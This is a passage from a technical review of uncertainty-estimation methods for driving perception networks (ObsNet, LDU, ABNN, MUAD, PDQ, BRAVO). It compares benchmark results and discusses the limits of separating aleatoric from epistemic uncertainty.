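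ConfidNet is hard to train for a good network, because such a network makes few mistakes on the available training images. In tests by Besnier and colleagues on BDD-Anomaly, ConfidNet did better than MCP with an older segmentation network, with an FPR95 of 61.6% compared with 63.5%. With the newer DeepLabv3+, it did worse, at 64.5% compared with 60.3%. They attribute this to the newer network's higher accuracy, which leaves ConfidNet fewer errors to learn from.

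ObsNet creates more errors. Besnier and colleagues freeze the segmentation network and train a second network of the same design, the observer, to predict for each pixel whether the label is wrong. The observer receives the image and the segmentation network's intermediate signals as well as its output. During training, they change a small region of each image so that the segmentation network mislabels it:

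$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\,\Omega$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\mathcal{L}$ is the segmentation error and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is its slope with respect to each pixel value. The mask $\Omega$ is 1 inside a randomly shaped region and 0 elsewhere. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, a pixel at 0.40 inside the region moves to 0.42 or 0.38, whichever increases the error, and a person would barely notice the change. The existing labels then show which pixels the segmentation network got wrong, so nobody has to collect or label unknown objects.

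Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet on StreetHazards, BDD-Anomaly and CamVid OOD, a new version of CamVid with an animal pasted into each of its 233 test images. The Deep Ensemble had three members. The scores are percentages and cover ordinary labelling errors as well as unknown objects.

| Method | CamVid OOD AUROC | FPR95 | StreetHazards AUROC | FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
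| MCP | 83.2 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 65.5 | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| ConfidNet | 85.1 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 61.6 |
| Deep Ensemble | 87.7 | 56.2 | 88.9 | 51.7 | 82.3 | 60.3 |
| MC Dropout | 90.1 | 49.3 | 92.2 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 61.1 |
| ObsNet | 90.9 | 44.6 | 92.7 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 60.3 |

ObsNet has the best AUROC on all three datasets, though its lead over MC Dropout is small. Its larger advantage is speed, as it ran 21 times faster than MC Dropout's 50 passes on the same graphics card. But it roughly doubles the memory and computation of the segmentation network, which Besnier and colleagues call "not ideal for real time applications".

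Much of ObsNet's result on CamVid OOD comes from the local changes. Without them, its FPR95 was 54.2%, worse than MC Dropout's. It fell to 53.2% when training changed every pixel, 47.4% when it changed a square region and 44.6% when it changed a random shape. The intermediate signals matter even more. When Besnier and colleagues removed them from the version trained without local changes, FPR95 rose from 54.2% to 81.3%, far worse than MCP's. A smaller observer scored 60.3%. By contrast, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), the longer ConfidNet paper, found no benefit from a deeper confidence network, but it tested this on errors in ordinary image classification.

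When Besnier and colleagues instead trained the segmentation network itself on the altered images, its mIoU on CamVid OOD fell from 49.6% to 41.6%. A separate observer leaves every predicted label unchanged, which is what a car maker with a validated network needs.

ObsNet also raises many alarms at the edges of ordinary objects. A crowd of pedestrians contains so many edges that it can get a higher average error score than a single unknown object in the road. *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a detector that outlines objects without naming them. The method ignores error scores outside the outlines and averages those inside each one to give one score per object.

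On CamVid OOD, with only the pasted animals as the class to detect, the outlines reduced FPR95 from 40.5% to 31.3% using a detector trained on street scenes, and to 8.7% using one trained on COCO, a broad collection of everyday photographs. But COCO's labelled classes include zebras, giraffes and elephants, which are among the pasted animals, so the second detector had been trained to recognise some of the "unknown" objects. On StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, Besnier and colleagues could not compute FPR95 for whole objects because neither detector found enough of the unknown ones. An object that the detector misses gets no score, however high the observer's error estimates are.

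### LDU: uncertainty from one pass

ObsNet needs a second network because MCP can't reveal an unknown object whose features in the segmentation network resemble those of a known one. Features are the numbers that the layers before the last compute from the image around each pixel. Training rewards features that separate the known classes, but it doesn't penalise the network for giving a sofa on the road the same features as a car. Researchers call it feature collapse when unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones. The last layer then can't distinguish the sofa from a car.

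Most single-pass methods try to prevent this by tying distances between features to distances between images. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$, they require

$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

This is a Lipschitz constraint with two bounds. If $L_1$ is 0.5 and $L_2$ is 2, images 10 units apart must have features between 5 and 20 units apart. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features.

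Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain why the constraint is hard to apply to road scenes. One way to enforce it is to limit the size of the weights, but training can then fail unless engineers tune the limit carefully. Penalising steep slopes instead can make training slow and unstable. Spectral normalisation is more stable but only works for images of one fixed size, a serious restriction for high-resolution segmentation. Distance between images is also a poor guide to similarity, because with so many pixels most images are about equally far apart.

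In their experiments on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the constraint raised a classifier's AUROC from 80.3% to 84.0% and slightly improved its accuracy. But on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, it reduced segmentation mIoU from 76.8% to 58.4%.

LDU, short for Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty, drops the constraint on the feature extractor. It inserts a layer that compares each feature vector $z$ with a set of learned reference vectors $p_i$, called prototypes. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

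$$\cos(z,p_i)=\frac{z\cdot p_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

For example, the feature vector (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with the prototype (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). These values lie between −1 and 1, whereas ordinary distances can grow without limit and destabilise training. LDU then computes $e^{-\cos(z,p_i)}$ for each prototype, giving 0.38 and 1 in the example, and passes the results to two small output layers, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the size of the error. The number of prototypes need not match the number of classes.

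Left to the ordinary training error alone, the prototypes might all become the same, or the network might rely on just one. Franchi and colleagues add three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left(-\sum_{i<j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert+\sum_i s_i\log s_i+\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}\right)$$

The first sum gets smaller as the prototypes move apart. In the second, $s_i$ is prototype $i$'s share after a softmax over the similarities, and the sum is lowest when the shares are equal. With two prototypes, it is 0 if one has the full share and −0.69 if each has half. The last term trains the error output. In each training batch, Franchi and colleagues rescale the task errors so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.6 and 2.1 would become targets of 0, 0.25 and 1.

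The next table compares LDU with other methods on BDD-Anomaly and on the clear-weather images with unknown objects in MUAD. All values are percentages.

| Method | BDD-Anomaly mIoU | AUROC | FPR95 | MUAD mIoU | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, MCP | 52.8 | 86.0 | 27.7 | 57.3 | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| MC Dropout | 49.5 | 85.2 | 29.3 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 45.8 |
| Deep Ensemble | 57.6 | 87.0 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 87.1 | 37.6 |
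| LDU | 55.1 | 87.1 | 26.2 | 58.3 | 88.2 | 35.5 |

LDU detects unknown objects on MUAD better than the Deep Ensemble, especially in AUPR (44.2% against 28.0%). On the real photographs of BDD-Anomaly, its mIoU is 2.5 points lower than the ensemble's and its FPR95 is slightly higher. LDU is the best calibrated method on Cityscapes, with an ECE of 0.089 against the ensemble's 0.114, but on CIFAR-10 its ECE is worse than that of most other single-pass methods.

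LDU's clearest advantage is computational. It segmented an image in 14 milliseconds, the same as a single network, while the Deep Ensemble took 56 and MC Dropout 199. Training LDU took 7% longer per image than training a single network, and both had about 39.8 million parameters.

Franchi and colleagues also applied LDU to estimating distance from a single camera image, using the KITTI driving dataset. They scored the uncertainty by removing pixels from most to least uncertain and comparing the remaining error with what a perfect ordering would leave, so zero is ideal. With five prototypes, LDU scored 0.08, the same as a Deep Ensemble of three networks, and took 45 milliseconds per image compared with the ensemble's 133. But a network that outputs a mean and a variance, a much older idea, also scored 0.08 in 45 milliseconds. LDU's average depth error was only slightly lower than that network's,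 so its benefit here is small.

LDU does not guarantee that the features of unknown and known objects will stay separate. Training the prototypes and output layers with the rest of the network also changes the labels it predicts, so a car maker would have to validate the new network.

### ABNN: a trained network made random

ABNN, the Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network, keeps most of an existing network's weights. It changes the normalisation layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer rescales each internal signal $h$ by subtracting its mean $\hat\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, then multiplies the result by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. Franchi and colleagues add noise to the multiplication:

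$$\frac{h-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\,\gamma\,(1+\alpha\epsilon)+\beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh random draw from a standard Gaussian, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise. On the driving datasets $\alpha$ was 0.01. With that value, if $\gamma$ is 2 and the draw is 1.5, the multiplier becomes 2.03.

After this change, Franchi and colleagues train only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This took 5 passes through the training data on CIFAR-10, compared with 200 for the original network, and 6 to 10 on the driving datasets. They repeat the training from the same starting network to make several versions, typically three or four. To make the versions differ, they can give randomly chosen classes several times the usual weight when training each version. At prediction time, they draw noise several times for each version and average all the results.

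With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, training took 2.0 hours in total, compared with 1.7 for a single network and 6.8 for a Deep Ensemble. If the network is already trained, the method needs only about 20 more minutes. Franchi and colleagues counted 0.16 million extra parameters to store, compared with 70.56 million for the ensemble.

This saving does not apply to prediction. In the CIFAR tests, Franchi and colleagues made nine predictions per image, using three versions of the network with three noise draws each. Nine passes in sequence would take 126 milliseconds at the 14 milliseconds per pass measured for LDU's segmentation network. Adding versions improved the results but adding noise draws barely changed them, so most of the draws may be unnecessary. ABNN therefore seems to work mainly as a small ensemble of fine-tuned copies.

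Those copies disagree very little. Franchi and colleagues measured the disagreement as mutual information, which was 0.00014 on familiar images and 0.00052 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.139 and 0.179 for an ordinary BNN. But ABNN's disagreement rose more in relative terms, by a factor of 3.8 compared with 1.3, and a detector of unfamiliar images needs that rise. The BNN is a weak comparison, though, since it was only 76% accurate on CIFAR-10.

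In the classification tests, ABNN usually came close to the Deep Ensemble on unfamiliar images but did not match its accuracy. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it had an FPR95 of 17.5%, compared with 15.5% for the ensemble and 23.6% for a single network. FPR95 had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across several training runs of the single network, so the gap between ABNN and the ensemble could be partly chance, even though the reported scores are averages. With a wider network, MC Dropout had a lower FPR95 than ABNN, at 12.8% against 16.3%. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, ABNN had the lowest FPR95, at 55.1% against the ensemble's 60.3%, but was 1.1 points less accurate.

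On the driving datasets, Franchi and colleagues reported the following results, in percent.

| Dataset | Method | mIoU | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | One network | 53.9 | 86.6 | 35.7 |
| | Deep Ensemble | 55.6 | 87.9 | 30.3 |
| | ABNN | 53.8 | 88.4 | 32.0 |
| BDD-Anomaly | One network | 47.6 | 85.2 | 28.8 |
| | Deep Ensemble | 51.1 | 84.8 | 28.6 |
| | ABNN | 48.8 | 85.7 | 29.0 |
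| MUAD | One network | 57.3 | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| | Deep Ensemble | 58.3 | 87.1 | 37.6 |
| | ABNN | 62.0 | 91.6 | 21.7 |

ABNN's StreetHazards results are close to those of LP-BNN, which had an FPR95 of 32.6% but needs training from scratch. On BDD-Anomaly, ABNN detects anomalies about as well as the single network.

On MUAD, briefly training the normalisation layers worked surprisingly well, raising mIoU by almost five points and nearly halving the false alarms, although the same procedure did little on the other datasets. The scores for the single network and the Deep Ensemble are identical to those in the 2022 LDU paper, which suggests that Franchi and colleagues reused them. If ABNN started from a newer and better network, part of the improvement came from that network. A fair test would compare ABNN with the network it started from.

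ABNN also slightly changes the labels the network predicts. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.8%, compared with 78.3% for the single network. A car maker using ABNN would avoid most of the retraining but would still have to check the new predictions.

### Can a learned error predictor recognise new kinds of failure?

ConfidNet, ObsNet and LDU's error output all learn from mistakes made during training, so they may miss other kinds of mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that predictors such as ConfidNet may fail when the classifier has high training accuracy. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), lists generating errors as one direction for future work.

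LDU shows the problem on a toy dataset of points in two crescent shapes. After ordinary training, its error output marked only the area between the two classes as uncertain and gave high confidence to points far from all the data. Franchi and colleagues corrected this by training the error output again on artificial outliers. They skipped this step in their image tests because they did not see the same failure there and would have needed a realistic way to generate unknown objects.

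Besnier and colleagues argue that local perturbations can produce as many failures as are needed to train the observer. They also argue that the altered regions fall just outside the boundaries of the known classes, where unknown objects would also fall. The tests on pasted animals and StreetHazards objects support this, because the observer was trained on neither. *SAFE* (2023), a method from another group, finds unknown objects with a trained object detector and also uses adversarial perturbations.

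A detector trained on one kind of artificial failure may miss others, as detectors trained on one type of adversarial attack often do. Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet on attacked images, where its FPR95 was 42.1%, compared with 52.8% for MC Dropout. But they made these attacks with the same gradient method they used in training, and changed only the shape of the attacked region, to a square.

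The benefit was also smallest on real photographs. Local perturbations reduced ObsNet's FPR95 by 9.6 points on CamVid OOD and 5.4 on StreetHazards, but by only 2.1 on BDD-Anomaly. With DeepLabv3+ on BDD-Anomaly, the complete method's FPR95 was 58.8%, against 60.3% for MCP, and the car would have to run a second full network to get that 1.5-point improvement.

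## Do the uncertainty estimates hold up in bad weather and with unknown objects?

Nobody can label how unsure a network should be about a pixel, so researchers test uncertainty estimates indirectly. They make the images harder in a known way and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. This is difficult with real photographs because bad-weather images often come from different places than the training images, so a drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar streets as well as rain. Franchi and colleagues built the MUAD dataset in a simulator, where they could control the weather and the objects.

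### MUAD: weather and unknown objects, separately and together

MUAD has 10,413 synthetic images: 3,420 for training, 492 for validation and 6,501 for testing. The training and validation images show only normal weather and leave out nine classes: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and garbage bags. The test images form seven subsets:

- normal conditions
- normal conditions with the sun directly overhead
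- unknown objects in normal weather
- medium fog, rain or snow
- severe fog, rain or snow
- medium bad weather with unknown objects
- severe bad weather with unknown objects

Franchi and colleagues set the intensity of the weather by eye, since they knew of no standard scale.

They trained two segmentation networks, DeepLabv3+ and the small transformer SegFormer-B0, and used three methods to estimate confidence. In the table, ECE is a fraction and the other values are percentages.

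| Network and method | Normal mIoU | Normal ECE | Severe mIoU | Severe ECE | Severe, unknown objects: AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MCP | 68.9 | 0.014 | 22.5 | 0.457 | 60.2 | 75.5 |
| DeepLabv3+, Deep Ensemble | 69.8 | 0.013 | 23.9 | 0.450 | 61.0 | 72.1 |
| DeepLabv3+, MC Dropout | 65.3 | 0.017 | 27.7 | 0.385 | 68.6 | 67.5 |
| SegFormer, MCP | 69.0 | 0.014 | 30.0 | 0.240 | 65.6 | 70.1 |
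| SegFormer, Deep Ensemble | 70.0 | 0.012 | 31.7 | 0.317 | 59.4 | 72.9 |
| SegFormer, MC Dropout | 68.6 | 0.012 | 26.6 | 0.159 | 69.7 | 66.3 |

In severe weather, DeepLabv3+ loses two thirds of its mIoU, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grows from about 1 percentage point to 46. Its confidence falls much less than its accuracy. A Deep Ensemble barely helps, probably because all its members trained on the same clear images and make similar errors in fog. Switching to SegFormer reduces the calibration error more than adding either uncertainty method to DeepLabv3+.

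MC Dropout with SegFormer has the lowest calibration error in severe weather, but its mIoU is 3.4 points below that of the plain SegFormer. Oddly, the SegFormer ensemble is worse calibrated than the plain SegFormer. Averaging can't make an ensemble more confident than its members are on average, so those members were probably worse calibrated than the plain SegFormer in the table. If so, calibration in bad weather varies a lot from one training run to the next.

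Unknown objects become very hard to detect in severe weather. With plain DeepLabv3+, FPR95 rises from 39.4% in normal weather to 75.5%, and even the best combination has an FPR95 of 66.3%. The network labels ordinary cars and kerbs well in clear weather, but in a snowstorm its uncertainty is high for them too, which makes an unknown object such as a moose harder to distinguish.

Distance estimates show a similar trade-off. In severe weather, the root-mean-square error of a single depth network rises from 3.36 to 6.99. The error in the same conditions is 7.50 for a Deep Ensemble and 6.28 for MC Dropout. But the ensemble's uncertainty estimates rank its errors better. On the pixel-removal test used for LDU, where zero is ideal, the ensemble scores 1.18 and MC Dropout scores 1.38.

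### What PDQ adds for object detection

A detector draws boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel. The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by a set amount. It doesn't measure how unsure the detector is about the box's position, so David Hall and colleagues introduced probability-based detection quality (PDQ) in *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018).

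PDQ pairs real objects with detections to get the highest total score. *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019) defines two qualities for each pair. Label quality is the probability the detector assigns to the true class. Spatial quality rises when the detector assigns high probability to the object's pixels, and falls when it assigns probability to background pixels outside the true box. The pair's score is the geometric mean of the two qualities. For example, a label quality of 0.81 and a spatial quality of 0.49 give a score of √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63.

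Missed objects and false detections then lower the total, according to the formula in *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019):

$$\text{PDQ} = \frac{N_{\text{matched}}}{N_{\text{matched}}+N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}}\times \text{average pair score}$$

Three matched objects with an average score of 0.63, one false detection and two missed objects give 3/6 × 0.63, or about 0.32.

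On MUAD, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN, with a ResNet101 backbone, had an mAP of 39.9% and a PDQ of 16.9% in normal conditions. In severe weather with unknown objects, these fell to 12.4% and 3.9%. Most of the drop was due to the weather, since unknown objects in normal weather reduced mAP only to 35.9% and PDQ to 14.3%.

PDQ falls when a detector misses more objects, even if its uncertainty estimates for the others stay equally good, so the drop in PDQ doesn't prove that the estimates got worse. In relative terms, PDQ fell by 77% and mAP by 69%, so missed and false detections may explain much of the drop. Gaussian YOLOv3, a detector designed to estimate uncertainty in its box positions, scored only 2.2% PDQ even in normal conditions, but its mAP was also much lower, at 20.8%.

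PDQ has other limits for driving. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that the result depends on the threshold users must set to filter out low-scoring detections beforehand. PDQ also applies only to boxes in the image and does not extend easily to the three-dimensional boxes a planner needs.

### Is bad weather missing data or missing visibility?

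Franchi and colleagues treat unfamiliar weather as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, but they add in their supplement that more training data can reduce this uncertainty, which would make it epistemic.

In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a network trained on Cityscapes scored an mIoU of 11.5% on one set of night images and 19.2% on another. A network trained on photographs of fog, night, rain and snow scored 50.6% and 55.8%. Much of the first network's failure was therefore due to missing knowledge that suitable training data can provide.

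Lost visibility may explain part of the remaining error. Night was still the hardest condition in *LiDSeg* (2026), even for networks trained on all four conditions together, which reached an mIoU of only 54.9% to 56.0% at night. But another network, HRNet-W48, scored higher on the same night benchmark, so darkness doesn't account for all of that error.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that such cases fit neither of the usual two categories. In Young's example, all training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. The model must predict a label in another region, where a single hidden fact determines the answer. One label from the second region would reveal that fact, but more data from the first never will. The entropy formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, yet it doesn't meet the common definition of epistemic uncertainty,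 because it never shrinks as training data of the same kind accumulate.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from a different source. Uncertainty about weather absent from training is largely of the second kind. A car maker could add a million clear-weather images without teaching the network how a car looks in fog. Young also calculates how uncertainty falls when a small share of the data comes from the needed source. If one image in 10,000 shows snow, routine collection must gather thousands of images before uncertainty about snow falls much.

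Young's results also cast doubt on ensembles as a remedy. For two idealised kinds of training, Young proves that disagreement between ensemble members depends on the training procedure and not on the true epistemic uncertainty. In one, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains. However, the theorems don't directly cover the segmentation networks in MUAD.

### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

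The distinction would be useful if a system could measure it. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) give the example of an unfamiliar but clearly visible object, which a human or a better model might recognise. If something hides the object, asking a human doesn't help, and the system needs a new picture.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether existing methods can make this distinction. On ImageNet, they used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty of twelve methods, including Deep Ensembles and MC Dropout, into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 would mean that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in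 the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

de Jong and colleagues dispute the test. If images that are hard to see are also unfamiliar, they argue, two correct estimates will be correlated. They instead changed one source of uncertainty at a time. Training on as little as 1% of the data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling labels should raise only the aleatoric one. No method passed fully. A Deep Ensemble did best, and on ImageNet its epistemic estimate behaved as it should, but its aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of training data.

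For street scenes, the evidence is somewhat better. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) trained segmentation networks on images from the video game GTA5 and tested them on real photographs from Cityscapes, a shift that should cause epistemic uncertainty. To create aleatoric uncertainty, they randomly swapped some class labels, such as "sidewalk" or "car", a third of the time. The epistemic estimates responded to the new images but not to the swapped labels. The aleatoric estimates changed little with the new images but captured the swapped labels only partly. The separation was much weaker on lung scans, where human experts disagreed about the outlines. Kahl and colleagues conclude that separation works on simulated data but not reliably on real data. The street-scene result is consistent with this because its ambiguity was artificial.

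Starting from a pretrained network may make it harder to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which treats zero correlation as ideal, reports a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty in a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 in one trained from scratch.

Researchers also disagree about what they want to measure. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case where only two candidate models remain and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible.

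Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that two categories cannot cover all the quantities researchers care about. They propose measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a car detects something that has a 2% chance of being a solid obstacle. If needless braking has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 100, the expected loss is 2 for driving on and 0.98 for braking, so the car should brake, and the uncertainty is 0.98. Choosing that action doesn't require knowing whether the 2% comes from fog or from an unfamiliar object, although an engineer deciding what data to collect still needs to know.

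### Two challenges and a simple winner

In 2023, Franchi, Bursuc and others opened the problem to outside teams through a competition on MUAD's synthetic images. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2023) report 73 registered teams and 19 public results in *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results*. Plain MCP with DeepLabv3+ had an AUROC of 73.4% and an FPR95 of 52.5%. The winning team reached an AUROC of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 17.2%. The runner-up's AUROC was 0.01 points lower, but its FPR95 was better, at 15.0%.

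The top two teams combined predictions from large networks and added simulated bad weather to their training images. This made the weather more familiar to the networks, so the results are weaker evidence of how a network would perform in conditions it wasn't trained for. The winning team also pretrained on Cityscapes, whose labelled classes include trains, motorcycles and bicycles, three of MUAD's nine "unknown" classes. The team found that longer training improved segmentation but made unknown objects harder to detect.

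The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested models on real photographs, some of them altered. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) lists Bursuc as one of three organisers, all from valeo.ai. The test has six subsets. ACDC contains real scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night, and SegmentMeIfYouCan contains real photographs of unusual objects on the road. The other four are altered Cityscapes photographs. The organisers made three of these by adding raindrops, light flares or unknown objects, and took the fourth, which has random backgrounds, from an existing dataset. Teams could train only on labelled Cityscapes images in one track, but could combine several driving datasets in the other.

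BRAVO's ranking resembles the combined score that Bursuc suggested in 2023. A semantic score covers accuracy, calibration and the detection of mislabelled pixels, and a second score covers the detection of unknown objects. The final index is their harmonic mean, so a weak result on either pulls it down sharply. For example, an entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 got an index of 33.6, compared with an ordinary average of 44.4. The next table shows selected results from the Cityscapes-only track.

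| Entry | Semantic | Unknown objects | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large, linear decoder | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2, small, linear decoder | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2, giant, Mask2Former decoder | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| ImageNet pretraining, small, linear decoder | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| ObsNet | 51.5 | 40.5 | 45.3 |

*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the winning entry. The team took DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images, added a single linear layer to turn its features into class scores, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They used MCP as the confidence, with no special uncertainty method.

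The choice of pretraining made a large difference. With the same small transformer and linear layer, DINOv2 scored 69.9 and a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 54.1. The training method changed along with the data, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more. DINOv2 pretraining didn't improve calibration, with an ECE of 2.5% compared with 1.7% for the ImageNet version. Increasing model size also stopped helping at some point. With the same patch size, the giant DINOv2 scored 76.1 and the large one 77.2.

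ObsNet, which the organisers ran as a baseline, came far behind. It monitored a DeepLabv3+ network without DINOv2's pretraining, so its low score doesn't show whether an observer would improve a stronger model. Kerssies and colleagues leave open whether specialised methods remain useful on top of large pretrained models. The winner of the other track, which scored 62.6, provides one small test. Its team added a clustering step for unknown objects to a large pretrained network, which raised the index by only 0.5 points.

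The winning network still fails to flag many of its own mistakes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled familiar pixels, it also accepts 38.8% of the mislabelled ones. It does better on unknown objects, where its FPR95 is 12.9%. Using the giant model and replacing the linear layer with the more elaborate Mask2Former decoder reduced the FPR95 to 4.5% but raised the share of accepted mistakes to 63.6%. Across all submissions, the two component scores were uncorrelated, so a network's results in rain are almost no help in predicting how well it detects unknown objects.

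Vu and colleagues conclude that strong pretrained models matter more than elaborate designs built on top of them, but that progress will need both. Cityscapes has no labels for the "unknown" objects, but DINOv2's pretraining images may well include similar ones. This is an advantage for a car maker, but it means that BRAVO measures how well a network handles objects missing from its labels, which may be easier than handling objects missing from all of its training.

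### From labelled pixels to driving decisions

Since 2025, Bursuc and his colleagues at valeo.ai have also applied large-scale pretraining to models that choose how to drive. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) first train a model to predict the next frames of driving videos. A companion model, VaVAM, then uses what the video model has learned to produce a path for the car by imitating recorded driving. Scaling improved the generated video, but the relationship between model size, data and safety was "complex" when the model controlled a car in simulation, so a better video model may not drive more safely.

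*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, which generates several candidate paths and scores each for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. It matched or outperformed strong existing systems on three driving benchmarks. The VaVAM and DrivoR abstracts don't list uncertainty estimates among their results. DrivoR's safety score predicts whether a path is safe, not how uncertain that prediction is, and the prediction can be wrong in an unfamiliar scene, just as a high class probability can be.

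On October 13, 2026, Valeo announced a partnership with KE:SAI, a non-profit research laboratory in Tübingen and Paris, to build an open-source driving system. According to KE:SAI (2026), the partners want one compact model that can drive different vehicles with different sensors. They plan to train it on recorded driving and then expose it to rare and dangerous situations in simulation. They say they are working in the open because nearly all driving models in the industry are proprietary, which leaves car makers dependent on technology they cannot inspect. The announcement doesn't mention uncertainty estimation. Training on simulated rare events could supply some of the data that MUAD's networks lacked in fog and snow, but it would not by itself warn the car when it meets something the simulation left out.
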